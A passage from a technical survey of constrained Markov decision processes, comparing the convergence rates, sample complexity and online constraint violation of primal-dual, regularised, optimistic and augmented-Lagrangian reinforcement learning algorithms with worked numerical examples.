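To bound the reward alone, the proof removes the cost term. Since λ starts at 0 and its square is never negative, the average of λ_t (V_c(π_t) − b) is at least −η₂/(2(1 − γ)²), so removing this term adds only a small error. Choosing η₂ proportional to 1/√T then gives the first bound.

To bound the excess cost, the proof compares λ_t with the largest multiplier allowed. This bounds the average lost reward plus 2/((1 − γ)ζ) times the average excess. A single policy attains both the average reward and the average cost, and the weight on the excess is at least 2λ⋆, so the earlier duality argument bounds the excess separately.

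Ding and colleagues prove that each update improves the penalised value at the current multiplier, but an update can still lower the reward or raise the cost. Their argument does not show that any particular policy is good.

### Why the policy oscillates

In the one-state example, p is the probability of the risky action, the constraint is p ≤ 0.4, and the correct value of the multiplier λ is 1. With both step sizes equal to 1, each NPG-PD update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(1 − λ) and adds p − 0.4 to λ. The following run starts from p = 0.5 and λ = 1.

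| Update | Policy p | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 19 | 0.11 | 2.13 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The policy and the multiplier never reach their correct values at the same time. At update 7 the multiplier is back at 1, but p has already fallen to 0.22, so the multiplier keeps falling. When p rises past 0.4 again, the multiplier is far too low to stop p from rising further. The swings also widen, and smaller constant steps slow this but do not reverse it.

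The average stays much closer to the limit because the multiplier accumulates the excess costs. As long as λ stays strictly inside its interval, the average of p over the first T policies is exactly 0.4 + (λ_T − 1)/T. After 14 updates λ is 0.96, so the average over the first 14 policies is 0.397, but the next policy has p = 0.78, almost twice the limit.

Later in the run, the multiplier reaches zero and stays there for several updates. The average cost then drops below the limit, which satisfies the constraint but loses reward. Smaller multiplier steps reduce this loss, so η₂ in the theorem decreases as T grows.

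### The trouble with mixture policies

An agent can get the average guarantee by using a mixture policy, but it has to store all T policies. In the calculation above, that could mean 49 million tables of action probabilities.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice of policy. A mixture of the first 14 policies in the example has an expected cost of 0.397, but seven of the policies exceed the limit, one with a cost of 0.72. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call relying on such a mixture dangerous for this reason. They also show NPG-PD oscillating in a small simulated world with a cliff.

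A designer who knows the model could replace the mixture with the single policy that has the averaged occupancy measure, but could solve the linear program directly instead.

### Regularisation

The oscillation dies out if the algorithm pulls both variables back a little at every step. In their paper on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues do this with RPG-PD, a regularised version of the method. It uses the Lagrangian

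L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b) + τ ( H(π) + λ²/2 ),

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy and τ is a small positive number. The policy maximises L_τ, so the entropy term pulls it towards uniform randomness. The multiplier minimises L_τ, so the quadratic term pulls it towards zero. The regularised problem has exactly one solution.

That solution differs from the constrained optimum. In the one-state example with τ = 0.08, it has p ≈ 0.48, so RPG-PD converges to a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.08. A designer therefore has to make τ small or tighten the limit.

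A small τ also weakens the damping. Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of exp(−ητ) per update, where η is the common step size, until it reaches a floor of order η/τ. Value errors scale with the square root of this distance, so an accuracy of ε requires η/τ of order ε². They choose τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, which requires about 1/ε⁶ updates. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an accuracy of 0.1 takes a million updates, compared with 100 for the average guarantee of NPG-PD.

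### Optimistic gradients

The policy and the multiplier overshoot because each is updated using the other's previous value. Ding and colleagues' second algorithm, OPG-PD, uses optimistic gradients to predict the next change. It takes a trial step with the previous gradient, computes a new gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to take the real step from the starting point. It needs no τ, so it converges to a solution of the original problem.

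The squared distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor 1/(1 + C) per update, so the number of updates needed to reach error ε grows only with a power of log(1/ε). The theorem requires every state to have a positive starting probability and all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often.

It also gives no useful lower bound for C. With 100 equally likely starting states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the formula for C can give about 10⁻³⁰ times the square of another unknown constant, which would make the guarantee worthless in practice despite its logarithmic rate.

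The algorithm did far better than this in simulation. Its distance to the optimum fell exponentially for step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, although the theorem never allows a step size of 0.2. In another test, which used the same step size for all methods, NPG-PD's final policy violated the constraint, RPG-PD's early oscillations died down, and OPG-PD hardly oscillated.

### Dual descent

Dual descent avoids the cycle by solving for the policy almost completely before each change to the multiplier λ. It relies on the small entropy reward τ, which makes the maximiser unique, so the policy's cost changes smoothly with λ.

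In the one-state example with τ = 0.1, the solution at λ = 1 is p = 0.5. Multiplier steps of size 0.1 then give p = 0.475, 0.456 and 0.442, and p continues down towards 0.4 without overshooting.

Lu and colleagues analyse dual descent with K policy updates between multiplier updates. The multiplier step is

λ ← (1 − βμ) λ + β (V_c(π) − b),

which the algorithm clips to a bounded interval. Here β is the step size and μ is the strength of a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. After the last step, a short extra run of policy updates at the final multiplier produces the policy to deploy.

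Earlier analyses of dual descent assumed coverage, which means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A robot that always starts at its charging station violates this assumption. Lu and colleagues avoid the assumption with two bounds that don't depend on how often the agent visits a state. When the multipliers change, the regularised action values in every state change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, and the action probabilities change by at most 1/τ times the change in those values.

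Without the quadratic penalty, the method needs Õ(1/ε⁴) policy updates. The policy's error after T multiplier steps is of order 1/(τ√T), so with τ set to about ε, the error falls to about ε when T is about 1/ε⁴. With the penalty, the error in the multiplier shrinks by a fixed proportion of order βμ at each step. If β and μ are both of order ε, the method needs about 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes only about log(1/ε) policy updates, so the total is Õ(1/ε²). The guarantee for a single final policy therefore requires at most a logarithmic factor more updates than NPG-PD's average guarantee, in terms of the dependence on ε.

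### From two loops to one

Solving the inner problem accurately after every multiplier change is cumbersome, and it should be unnecessary if the multiplier moves slowly, because the previous policy is then already close to the new solution. Lu and colleagues prove that a single policy update per multiplier step (K = 1) is enough. The method then becomes an ordinary primal-dual algorithm with regularisation and needs Õ(1/ε⁵) updates, or Õ(1/ε⁷) without the quadratic penalty on the multiplier.

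A better start improves the rate. Let the policy error be the largest difference between the logarithms of the current and the ideal action probabilities. When this error is small enough, each policy update roughly squares it, and K updates raise it to the power 2^K. If the algorithm first solves the problem for the initial multiplier accurately, which takes about log(1/ε) updates, the error stays small for the whole run. The total is then

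Õ( 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) ).

The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2, the exponent for full dual descent, as K grows. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra policy updates. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, one policy update per step requires a total of 10 million updates, compared with 10,000 for full dual descent and 10¹² for RPG-PD.

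Lu and colleagues compared their single-loop method with five others on a small problem. They tuned each method by grid search and chose settings whose final policy exceeded the limit by at most 0.001. Their method, which began with 50 policy updates at the initial multiplier, converged fastest and did not oscillate.

"Last iterate" means something different in each set of theorems. Ding and colleagues prove that the running sequence of policies and multipliers converges, while Lu and colleagues' theorems cover the policy produced by the extra run at the end. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a policy to deploy, but it does matter to someone who wants to stop the algorithm at an arbitrary moment.

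### The augmented Lagrangian

In their augmented Lagrangian paper, Lu and colleagues stabilise the policy with a quadratic penalty on the excess cost. With one constraint, the policy maximises

V_r(π) − (β/2) · max{ 0, V_c(π) − b + λ/β }²,

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-state example the maximiser is p = 0.4 + (1 − λ)/β, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At the correct multiplier λ = 1 it is exactly 0.4, whereas every p maximises the ordinary Lagrangian. With β = 10 and λ = 0 at the start, the method produces p = 0.5, 0.45, 0.425 and so on, halving the excess each time. Unlike RPG-PD, it converges to the limit itself.

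The drawback is that the penalty depends on the policy's total cost, so the inner problem is no longer an MDP with a fixed reward. It is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. The method needs O(1/ε²) multiplier updates and O(1/ε⁶) policy gradient evaluations, including those for the inner problems.

### Comparing the rates

The table gives the number of policy gradient evaluations needed for an ε-accurate final policy. It follows a comparison by Lu and colleagues. Their comparison also covers a 2022 dual method by Ying, Ding and Lavaei, a 2023 cutting-plane method by Gladin and colleagues, and a 2024 policy gradient method by Montenegro and colleagues. A bilevel method solves an inner problem accurately before each multiplier update.

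| Method | Evaluations | Constraints | Coverage needed? | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | Õ(1/ε²) | several | yes | bilevel |
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | O(log(1/ε)) | one | yes | bilevel |
| Gladin and colleagues | O(log(1/ε)), for very small ε | several | yes | bilevel |
| Montenegro and colleagues | O(1/ε²), constants may be unbounded | several | yes | single loop |
| RPG-PD | Õ(1/ε⁶) | one | disputed | single loop |
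| OPG-PD | O(log(1/ε)), constants may be unbounded | one | yes | single loop |
| Augmented Lagrangian | O(1/ε⁶) | several | yes | bilevel |
| Müller and colleagues (finite horizon) | O(1/ε¹⁰) | several | no | single loop |
| Dual descent | Õ(1/ε²) | several | no | bilevel |
| Dual descent, K = 1 | Õ(1/ε⁵) | several | no | single loop |
| Dual descent, K = 1, accurate start | Õ(1/ε^3.5) | several | no | single loop |

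All the logarithmic rates have limitations. The rate for OPG-PD depends on constants that may be unbounded, and the rate for the cutting-plane method holds only when ε is very small. The rate of Ying, Ding and Lavaei has neither problem, but it applies only to problems with one constraint and requires coverage. Ding and colleagues also report slightly slower logarithmic rates of log²(1/ε) for OPG-PD and log³(1/ε) for the cutting-plane method.

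Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD as needing coverage, but Ding and colleagues disagree. They say it needs no exploratory starting distribution, and their theorem assumes only a strictly feasible policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also lists RPG-PD and OPG-PD as single-constraint methods. Ding and colleagues say both extend readily to several constraints, but they state their theorems for one.

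A small τ makes the policy sensitive to estimation errors. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, an error of e in the estimated action values can shift the logarithms of the action probabilities by up to 4e/(τ(1 − γ)²). With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, an error of only 0.00001 can shift them by up to 0.4. An algorithm that learns values from data may therefore need a larger τ than the theorems for exact values suggest, despite the bias this introduces.

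### Meeting the limit exactly

All the rates in the table allow the final policy to exceed the limit by ε. To remove this excess, a designer can run the algorithm with a slightly lower limit, b − δ. For NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues prove that a δ of order ε brings the average excess cost to zero or below if ε is less than half the slack ζ. Individual policies, including the last one, may still exceed the limit.

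Ding and colleagues prove a stronger result for RPG-PD and OPG-PD. If ε is small enough and δ is chosen suitably, the policy satisfies the original limit after enough updates and earns within ε of the optimum. Earlier policies may violate the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real system.

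## How many samples does it take to find a near-optimal policy that obeys the constraint?

The algorithms in the previous section compute each policy's values from a known model. Without one, an agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, so its estimates of reward and cost are slightly wrong. If it has a generative model, the number of samples it needs depends heavily on how strictly the final policy must obey the limit. Relaxed feasibility, which lets the policy exceed the limit by up to ε, takes no more samples than an ordinary MDP, up to logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility, which allows no excess, takes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many, and no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

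Both results come from Vaswani and colleagues, who study discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, one constraint, and known reward and cost functions.

### The algorithm

1. Request N next states from the simulator for every state-action pair, which takes SAN samples in total, and use the observed frequencies as estimated transition probabilities.
2. Add an independent random number between 0 and ω to the reward of each pair.
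3. Replace the limit b with a slightly different limit b′.
4. For T rounds, find the best policy in the estimated model for the penalised reward r − λc, then change λ in proportion to that policy's excess cost over b′. Round the new λ to the nearest multiple of ε₁ between 0 and an upper bound U.
5. Return the mixture of the T policies.

Each round solves an ordinary MDP exactly, for example by policy iteration, whereas NPG-PD takes a single gradient step. The rounds use computing time but no further samples. Under relaxed feasibility, the number of rounds T grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴). With γ = 0.9, the maximum total reward is 10, and for ε = 1 the formula in the proof gives about 26 million rounds.

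### What the perturbation and the grid are for

A designer could instead solve the linear program for the estimated model with any solver. Vaswani and colleagues note that an existing bound for this approach is proportional to S²A rather than SA, because it relies on estimating every transition probability accurately. The random numbers and the grid of multipliers avoid the extra factor of S.

The analysis is difficult because the algorithm chooses its policies using the same samples it uses to evaluate them. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimated value is off by about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), ignoring constants and logarithms. But a policy chosen after seeing the samples may look good only by chance. Bounding the error for all policies at once would solve this problem but bring back the extra factor of S.

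The proof takes one state-action pair at a time and replaces that pair's estimated transitions with a loop that returns to the same state and gives a fixed reward u. The best policy in the altered model does not depend on the samples from that pair, and for the right u it is the same as the best policy in the original estimated model. A finite list of candidate values for u is enough if a small error in u leaves the best policy unchanged, which is the case when the best action in every state is better than the second best by at least some minimum gap.

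Adding random numbers to the rewards breaks ties and so creates this gap. The gap has to exist for every multiplier λ the algorithm might use. This is impossible if λ can take any value, because the best policy changes as λ increases, and two actions are tied at each change. The algorithm therefore only uses multiples of ε₁. In the one-state example, the tie is at λ = 1. The perturbation moves it to 1 plus the difference between the two random numbers, and the probability that the tie then falls on a multiple of ε₁ is zero.

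The guaranteed gap is about 10⁻¹⁵ with 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. N depends on the gap only through its logarithm, so even a gap this small has a limited effect on N. But the constants and logarithms in the proof multiply the basic rate by about 250,000 in this case, from 200,000 samples to 50 billion.

### Relaxed feasibility: loosening the limit

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the cost limit from b to b′ = b + 3ε/8. It takes enough samples to estimate the relevant costs to within 3ε/8 and the relevant rewards to within ε/4. The true optimum π⋆ then satisfies the loosened limit in the estimated model, so the best policy under that limit has an estimated reward at least as high as that of π⋆.

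The mixture may exceed b′ by another ε/4 in the estimated model, because T rounds do not solve the problem exactly. Its true cost is therefore at most b + 3ε/8 + ε/4 + 3ε/8 = b + ε. Four errors of at most ε/4 each account for the lost reward: one from the perturbation, one from the optimisation and two from estimation. Since every error only has to be of order ε, the total number of samples is

Õ( SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) ).

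This matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, which are CMDPs whose constraint never binds. The slack ζ does not appear because loosening the limit creates a slack of order ε even if ζ is zero, which keeps the multiplier λ below a constant times 1/(ε(1 − γ)). A large λ increases the sample count by at most a logarithmic factor, because the proof bounds the reward and cost errors separately and never multiplies the cost error by λ.

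### Strict feasibility: tightening the limit

To ensure strict feasibility, the algorithm uses a tighter limit, b′ = b − Δ. The errors in the estimated cost must then be smaller than Δ, or the true cost might exceed b. A larger Δ allows larger errors but reduces the reward. The bound on the multiplier implies that this loss is of order Δ/((1 − γ)ζ), so keeping it below ε requires a Δ of order ε(1 − γ)ζ.

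The cost estimates therefore need a precision of ε(1 − γ)ζ, whereas relaxed feasibility needs only ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the precision, which gives

Õ( SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) ).

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), which is the square of the ratio of the largest possible slack to the actual slack. The table uses 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, and ignores constants and logarithmic factors. Relaxed feasibility takes 200,000 samples in every row.

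| Slack ζ | Precision needed for costs | Samples for strict feasibility | Ratio to relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 200,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2 billion | 10,000 |

A slack of 10 means the limit is 10 and some policy has zero cost. No policy can exceed that limit, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and strict feasibility requires no extra samples.

### Why exact feasibility is expensive

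Vaswani and colleagues explain the lower bound with a choice between two actions. The first has a total reward of 1/(1 − γ) and a cost of b + ζ. The second has no reward and a cost of b − ζ. The best policy takes each with probability 1/2, so its expected cost is exactly b.

If the agent overestimates the cost of the second, safe action by a small amount e, it must take that action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), or roughly 1/2 + e/(4ζ), to stay within the limit according to its estimates. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the expected reward falls from 5 to about 4.97 if ζ = 1, but to 4.74 if ζ = 0.1. When the slack is small, each use of the safe action offsets little cost, so a small error has a larger effect on how often the agent must take it.

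The higher cost might be the true one, and equal probabilities would then violate the limit, so the agent has to take enough samples to tell the two cases apart.

The full proof embeds this choice in a larger problem. A tree of routing states leads to about S copies of a small component. In each copy, the agent can go to a state with no reward and a low cost, or to a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the rewarding state, it chooses among A actions, which differ only in the probability of staying there. Leaving that state ends the reward and raises the cost, so an action that keeps the agent there slightly longer gives slightly more total reward and slightly less total cost.

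In one version of the problem, a known component is slightly better than all the others. In each of the SA alternative versions, one other state-action pair is better still. Its lower cost lets the agent enter the rewarding state more often, which raises the optimal reward by at least ε. The direct difference in reward is only of order ε(1 − γ)ζ, too small to matter by itself. An algorithm that meets the strict standard on all versions must therefore test every pair, which takes about 1/((1 − γ)³(ε(1 − γ)ζ)²) samples each. Multiplying by SA gives the same rate as the upper bound. The theorem applies to discount factors close to 1 and to small ε and δ.

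This is a worst-case result, and its hard problems change with ε. For a fixed problem, the number of samples can grow more slowly as ε shrinks. For example, a 2024 paper by Jiang and Ye achieves a rate of Õ(1/ε).

### Estimating the slack

The strict version of the algorithm uses ζ, the limit minus the lowest achievable cost, to set b′ and U. An agent that does not know ζ can estimate it by ignoring the reward and minimizing the cost.

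The agent does not know in advance how precise this estimate must be. Vaswani and colleagues therefore start with an allowed error of 1/(1 − γ) and halve it each round. The agent stops when the estimated slack is at least nine times the allowed error, which guarantees a relative error of at most 1/8. If γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the allowed error starts at 10, and the agent stops by the eighth round, when the allowed error is about 0.08.

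Halving the error tolerance quadruples the number of samples, so the last round uses most of the samples, and the total is Õ(SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²)). Up to logarithmic factors, this total never exceeds the strict bound. If ζ is zero, the search never ends, but the strict bound is also infinite.

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) point out in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that any positive lower bound on ζ, such as the baseline margin d, can replace its exact value, though this requires more samples. Using half the true slack as the bound quadruples the number of samples.

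### Earlier bounds and their units

Tightening the limit to remove violations predates 2022. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) took the idea from online convex optimisation and applied it to CMDPs with a generative model. Their algorithm reached strict feasibility with a sample count that grows as 1/ε², improving on the best earlier rate of 1/ε⁵.

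Bai and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ, so total reward lies between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05 means 5% of the maximum. This is why their bound, SA/((1 − γ)²ζ²ε²), appears to be smaller than the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. In the units used here, ε and ζ are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes SA/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²). At γ = 0.9 this is ten times the later bound.

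For relaxed feasibility, the best earlier bound for a model-based method came from HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai in 2021. It was proportional to S²A, so the 2022 bound is smaller by a factor of S.

### Several constraints

With m constraints the algorithm keeps one multiplier for each, and the grid becomes m-dimensional. The number of grid points is then exponential in m, and its logarithm adds a factor of m to the sample count. Buckley and colleagues prove bounds of

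Õ( m SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) ) for relaxed feasibility and

Õ( m³ SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) ) for strict feasibility.

Ten constraints therefore multiply the strict bound by 1,000. The authors suspect that the cubic dependence on m is not optimal, because the bound of Bai and colleagues grows only linearly in m. The duality argument also suggests this, because it bounds the sum of the multipliers, so tightening every limit by the same Δ should lose no more reward with ten constraints than with one. For relaxed feasibility, the 2021 bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only as log m, but it has the extra factor of S, which is usually much larger than m.

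### Long-run average reward

When a process runs forever without discounting, 1/(1 − γ) can no longer serve as the horizon. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace it with two quantities that describe how long the starting state matters. B bounds the expected number of steps before a policy reaches the states it will keep revisiting. H_b, written H in the paper but renamed here because H already stands for the episode length, bounds the bias span. This span is the largest difference the starting state can make to total reward or cost, measured relative to the long-run average. Both bounds must hold for every deterministic policy.

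For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 at every step of a patrol loop and nothing during the 30 steps it needs to reach the loop. Then B is at least 30. By starting outside the loop, the robot misses out on 15 units of reward, so H_b is at least 15.

The bounds are Õ(SA(B + H_b)/ε²) for relaxed feasibility and Õ(SA(B + H_b)/(ζ²ε²)) for strict feasibility. The strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one, and ζ is at most 1 because average rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The two bounds for discounted problems also differ by a factor of 1/ζ² in the normalised units of Bai and colleagues.

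Wei and colleagues obtain these results by solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1. For relaxed feasibility they set 1 − γ = ε/(16(B + H_b)), which keeps the normalised discounted value within ε/16 of the long-run average. With this γ, the bound for discounted problems would give a rate of 1/ε³. To get 1/ε², they assume a limit on how much uncertainty about future reward and cost can build up along a trajectory under any deterministic policy. The agent must also know B and H_b and, for strict feasibility, a positive lower bound on ζ.

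The matching lower bound has two parts. The first is that any algorithm needs at least on the order of SAH_b/(ζ²ε²) samples on some problems, up to logarithmic factors. The second is a corresponding result for B, but it covers only algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often, so an algorithm that chose its samples adaptively might do better when B is much larger than H_b.

The returned policy picks one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, so a single run may stay above the limit permanently.

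### Learning from episodes

Without a simulator, the agent can sample a state-action pair only by reaching it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that this need not change the rates. For finite-horizon problems with one constraint, their algorithm needs

Õ( SAH³ / ε² ) episodes for relaxed feasibility and

Õ( SAH⁵ / (ζ²ε²) ) episodes for strict feasibility.

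With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and ζ = 1, these come to 50,000 and 5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², the finite-horizon counterpart of the ratio above.

The algorithm uses the same grid of multipliers and adds two elements. To encourage exploration, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of state-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried. It also updates a pair's estimated transitions only when the number of visits to that pair has doubled, using only the data collected since the last update. The model therefore changes rarely, which limits the number of cases the proof must cover.

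For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by Δ = ζε/(2H). Over K episodes, model errors can add up to about √(SAH³K) of excess cost, while the tighter limit provides a total margin of KΔ. The margin covers the excess once K exceeds about SAH³/Δ², or 4SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²), which is the rate for strict feasibility.

The paper's "zero violation" guarantee covers only the returned mixture of the policies from all K episodes, not each episode played during learning.

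The agent must know ζ, the horizon, and the numbers of states and actions. Liu and colleagues also assume that the reward and cost functions are known, but say the results extend easily to unknown ones. They mention a known safe policy with a known cost when discussing related work, but do not list one among the algorithm's inputs.

The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for ordinary episodic MDPs. The lower bound for the strict rate comes from Vaswani and colleagues, converted to the episodic setting by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. It applies to online learning because a simulator can generate episodes, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator.

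All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for very large problems unless the CMDP has extra structure, such as the linear features discussed in a later section.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent has to learn from a fixed record of past decisions. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues draws all its samples before it computes anything, so it works unchanged on a dataset with N independent transitions from every state-action pair. Their lower bound applies to such datasets too, because an algorithm with a generative model could collect one. Real records are rarely so balanced. With 10 states and 5 actions, a balanced dataset needs 50N transitions, but if the rarest pair makes up one transition in 10,000, the dataset needs about 10,000N to include N from that pair. Chen, Zhang and Wen developed a primal-dual method for learning from data collected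 by another policy, and described it as near-optimal in the title of their 2022 paper. No method can estimate the effects of an action that is missing from the record, so without further assumptions, a policy must avoid such actions to have a strict guarantee, even if the best policy would use them.

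## How much constraint violation builds up while an agent learns online?

The sample counts in the previous section concern only the policy that an algorithm returns, so the episodes played to find it may break the limit freely. On a real system, violations during those episodes matter too. An agent that starts without knowing the costs cannot avoid every violation because, as Müller and colleagues point out, it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it. At best, its total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. Agents that know a safe policy in advance can do better, as the next section explains.

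Weak violation of order √T is fairly easy to achieve. Strong violation, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones, is much harder to control, and until 2023 the algorithms that bounded it had to solve a linear program in every episode. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for finite-horizon problems with finitely many states and actions and unknown transitions, rewards and costs.

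### Optimism

Efroni and colleagues analysed four optimistic algorithms in 2020, in which the agent assumes the best about whatever it has not yet measured well. After n visits to a state-action pair, the estimates of its reward and cost are off by roughly 1/√n. The agent adds this amount to the estimated reward and subtracts it from the estimated cost. It also allows for errors in the estimated transitions. With high probability, π⋆ then satisfies the limit under these optimistic estimates, so the agent never rules it out.

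In the one-state example, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 and the limit is 0.4. If the agent's optimistic estimate of that cost is 0.8, it plays the risky action with probability p = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The true expected cost of this policy is 0.5, so the agent exceeds the limit by 0.1. Each trial of the risky action improves the estimate, and p falls towards 0.4.

### Why linear programming bounds strong violation

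OptCMDP solves the optimistic problem exactly before each episode, so its policy π_t satisfies the limit b in the optimistic model. The policy's true cost can therefore exceed b only by the error in estimating that cost. This holds in every episode, so the proof doesn't need low cost in some episodes to cancel violations in others. The errors shrink like 1/√n after n visits, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T, so strong violation is Õ(√T). The same argument gives strong regret of Õ(√T), because the optimistic reward of π_t is at least V_r(π⋆).

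The theorem assumes only that a feasible policy exists, not Slater's condition, and the slack ζ does not appear in the bound. WC-OPS, an algorithm that a later section covers under adversarial constraints, does not require Slater's condition either.

The drawback is that the agent must solve the linear program in every episode. The program has one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state, or 5,000 variables for 10 states, 5 actions and H = 10. A variant with a single estimated transition model needs only 500 variables. Its guarantee has the same leading √T term, but the terms that do not grow with T are much larger.

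### Why the Lagrangian algorithms bounded only weak violation

Efroni and colleagues' other two algorithms avoid the linear program by subtracting a penalty λc from the reward r, where c is the cost. OptDual-CMDP finds the best policy for an optimistic version of r − λc, plays it, and then changes λ in proportion to the estimated excess cost. OptPrimalDual-CMDP makes only one small policy update per episode, much like NPG-PD. Both have weak regret and weak violation of Õ(√T), and both need Slater's condition, which bounds λ.

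As in the section on convergence, the multiplier λ only accumulates the excess costs, so a bound on λ limits their sum but not the size of each individual excess.

The cycle from the section on duality, in which two of every five episodes are risky, shows the difference. In this run, the agent knows the one-state example exactly, uses η = 0.1, starts with λ = 0.98 and chooses the safe action when actions tie.

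| Episode | λ before the episode | Action | Excess cost | Weak violation so far | Strong violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | risky | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.04 | safe | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.00 | safe | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.96 | risky | +0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.02 | safe | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

After episode 5, λ is back at 0.98 and the cycle repeats. After 10,000 episodes, the weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 2,400. A smaller step size would not reduce the strong violation, because the agent always plays p = 0 or p = 1 and must play p = 1 in two episodes out of five to average 0.4.

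Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weakness was in the method, not just their proof, and left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could have strong guarantees. Simulations by Müller and colleagues support this suspicion. They ran the primal-dual algorithm for 4,000 episodes on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to go with high cost. The policies' costs kept swinging above and below the limit. The learning rate affected how often this happened but not the size of the swings.

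### First answers to the open question

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the first positive answer in 2023, with an augmented Lagrangian algorithm whose strong regret and strong violation are both Õ(√T). However, the agent must know a strictly safe policy in advance. Müller and colleagues, including all four original authors, later wrote that the algorithm lacks the desired computational efficiency.

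Their 2024 algorithm needs no safe policy and makes one update per episode, which takes little computation. It damps the oscillation with the regularised Lagrangian from the section on convergence, which adds an entropy reward of strength τ and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. The agent also uses an optimistic estimate of the entropy it will collect, because this entropy depends on the unknown transitions.

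Strong regret and strong violation are both of order T^0.93. The exponent comes from two terms in the bound on each episode's violation, τλ_max and a term proportional to 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest multiplier allowed. The algorithm sets τ = T^(−1/7) and lets λ_max grow as T^(1/14), which makes both terms of order T^(−1/14). Over T episodes they add up to T^(13/14), or about T^0.93. Ignoring constants, the bound on average violation falls to 0.1 only after 10¹⁴ episodes.

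In the simulations, the regularised policies settled much sooner than this suggests, but Müller and colleagues chose the parameters by experiment. With the theorem's parameters, regularisation would have taken many episodes to show any benefit. The theorem's λ_max and step size also depend on ζ, although the paper describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* that, for every target accuracy ε simultaneously, the number of episodes with an error above ε is at most polynomial in 1/ε. Their algorithm's policies therefore converge to an optimal one. Müller and colleagues instead fix τ based on a planned number of episodes, and a fixed τ leaves a permanent bias. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm has strong regret and violation of Õ(T^(6/7)).

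### Reaching √T with an abrupt multiplier

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) closed the remaining gap in the rate without regularisation. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, sets each multiplier to 0 if the optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the limit, and to (H + 1)/ζ if it is not.

The larger value exceeds every optimal multiplier, so the penalised value of π_t is at most V_r(π⋆), apart from estimation errors, even if π_t breaks the limit. The penalised value of π⋆ is at least V_r(π⋆), because π⋆ is feasible. Apart from the same errors, the penalised value of π⋆ minus that of π_t is therefore never negative, so a bound on the sum of these gaps also bounds each positive part.

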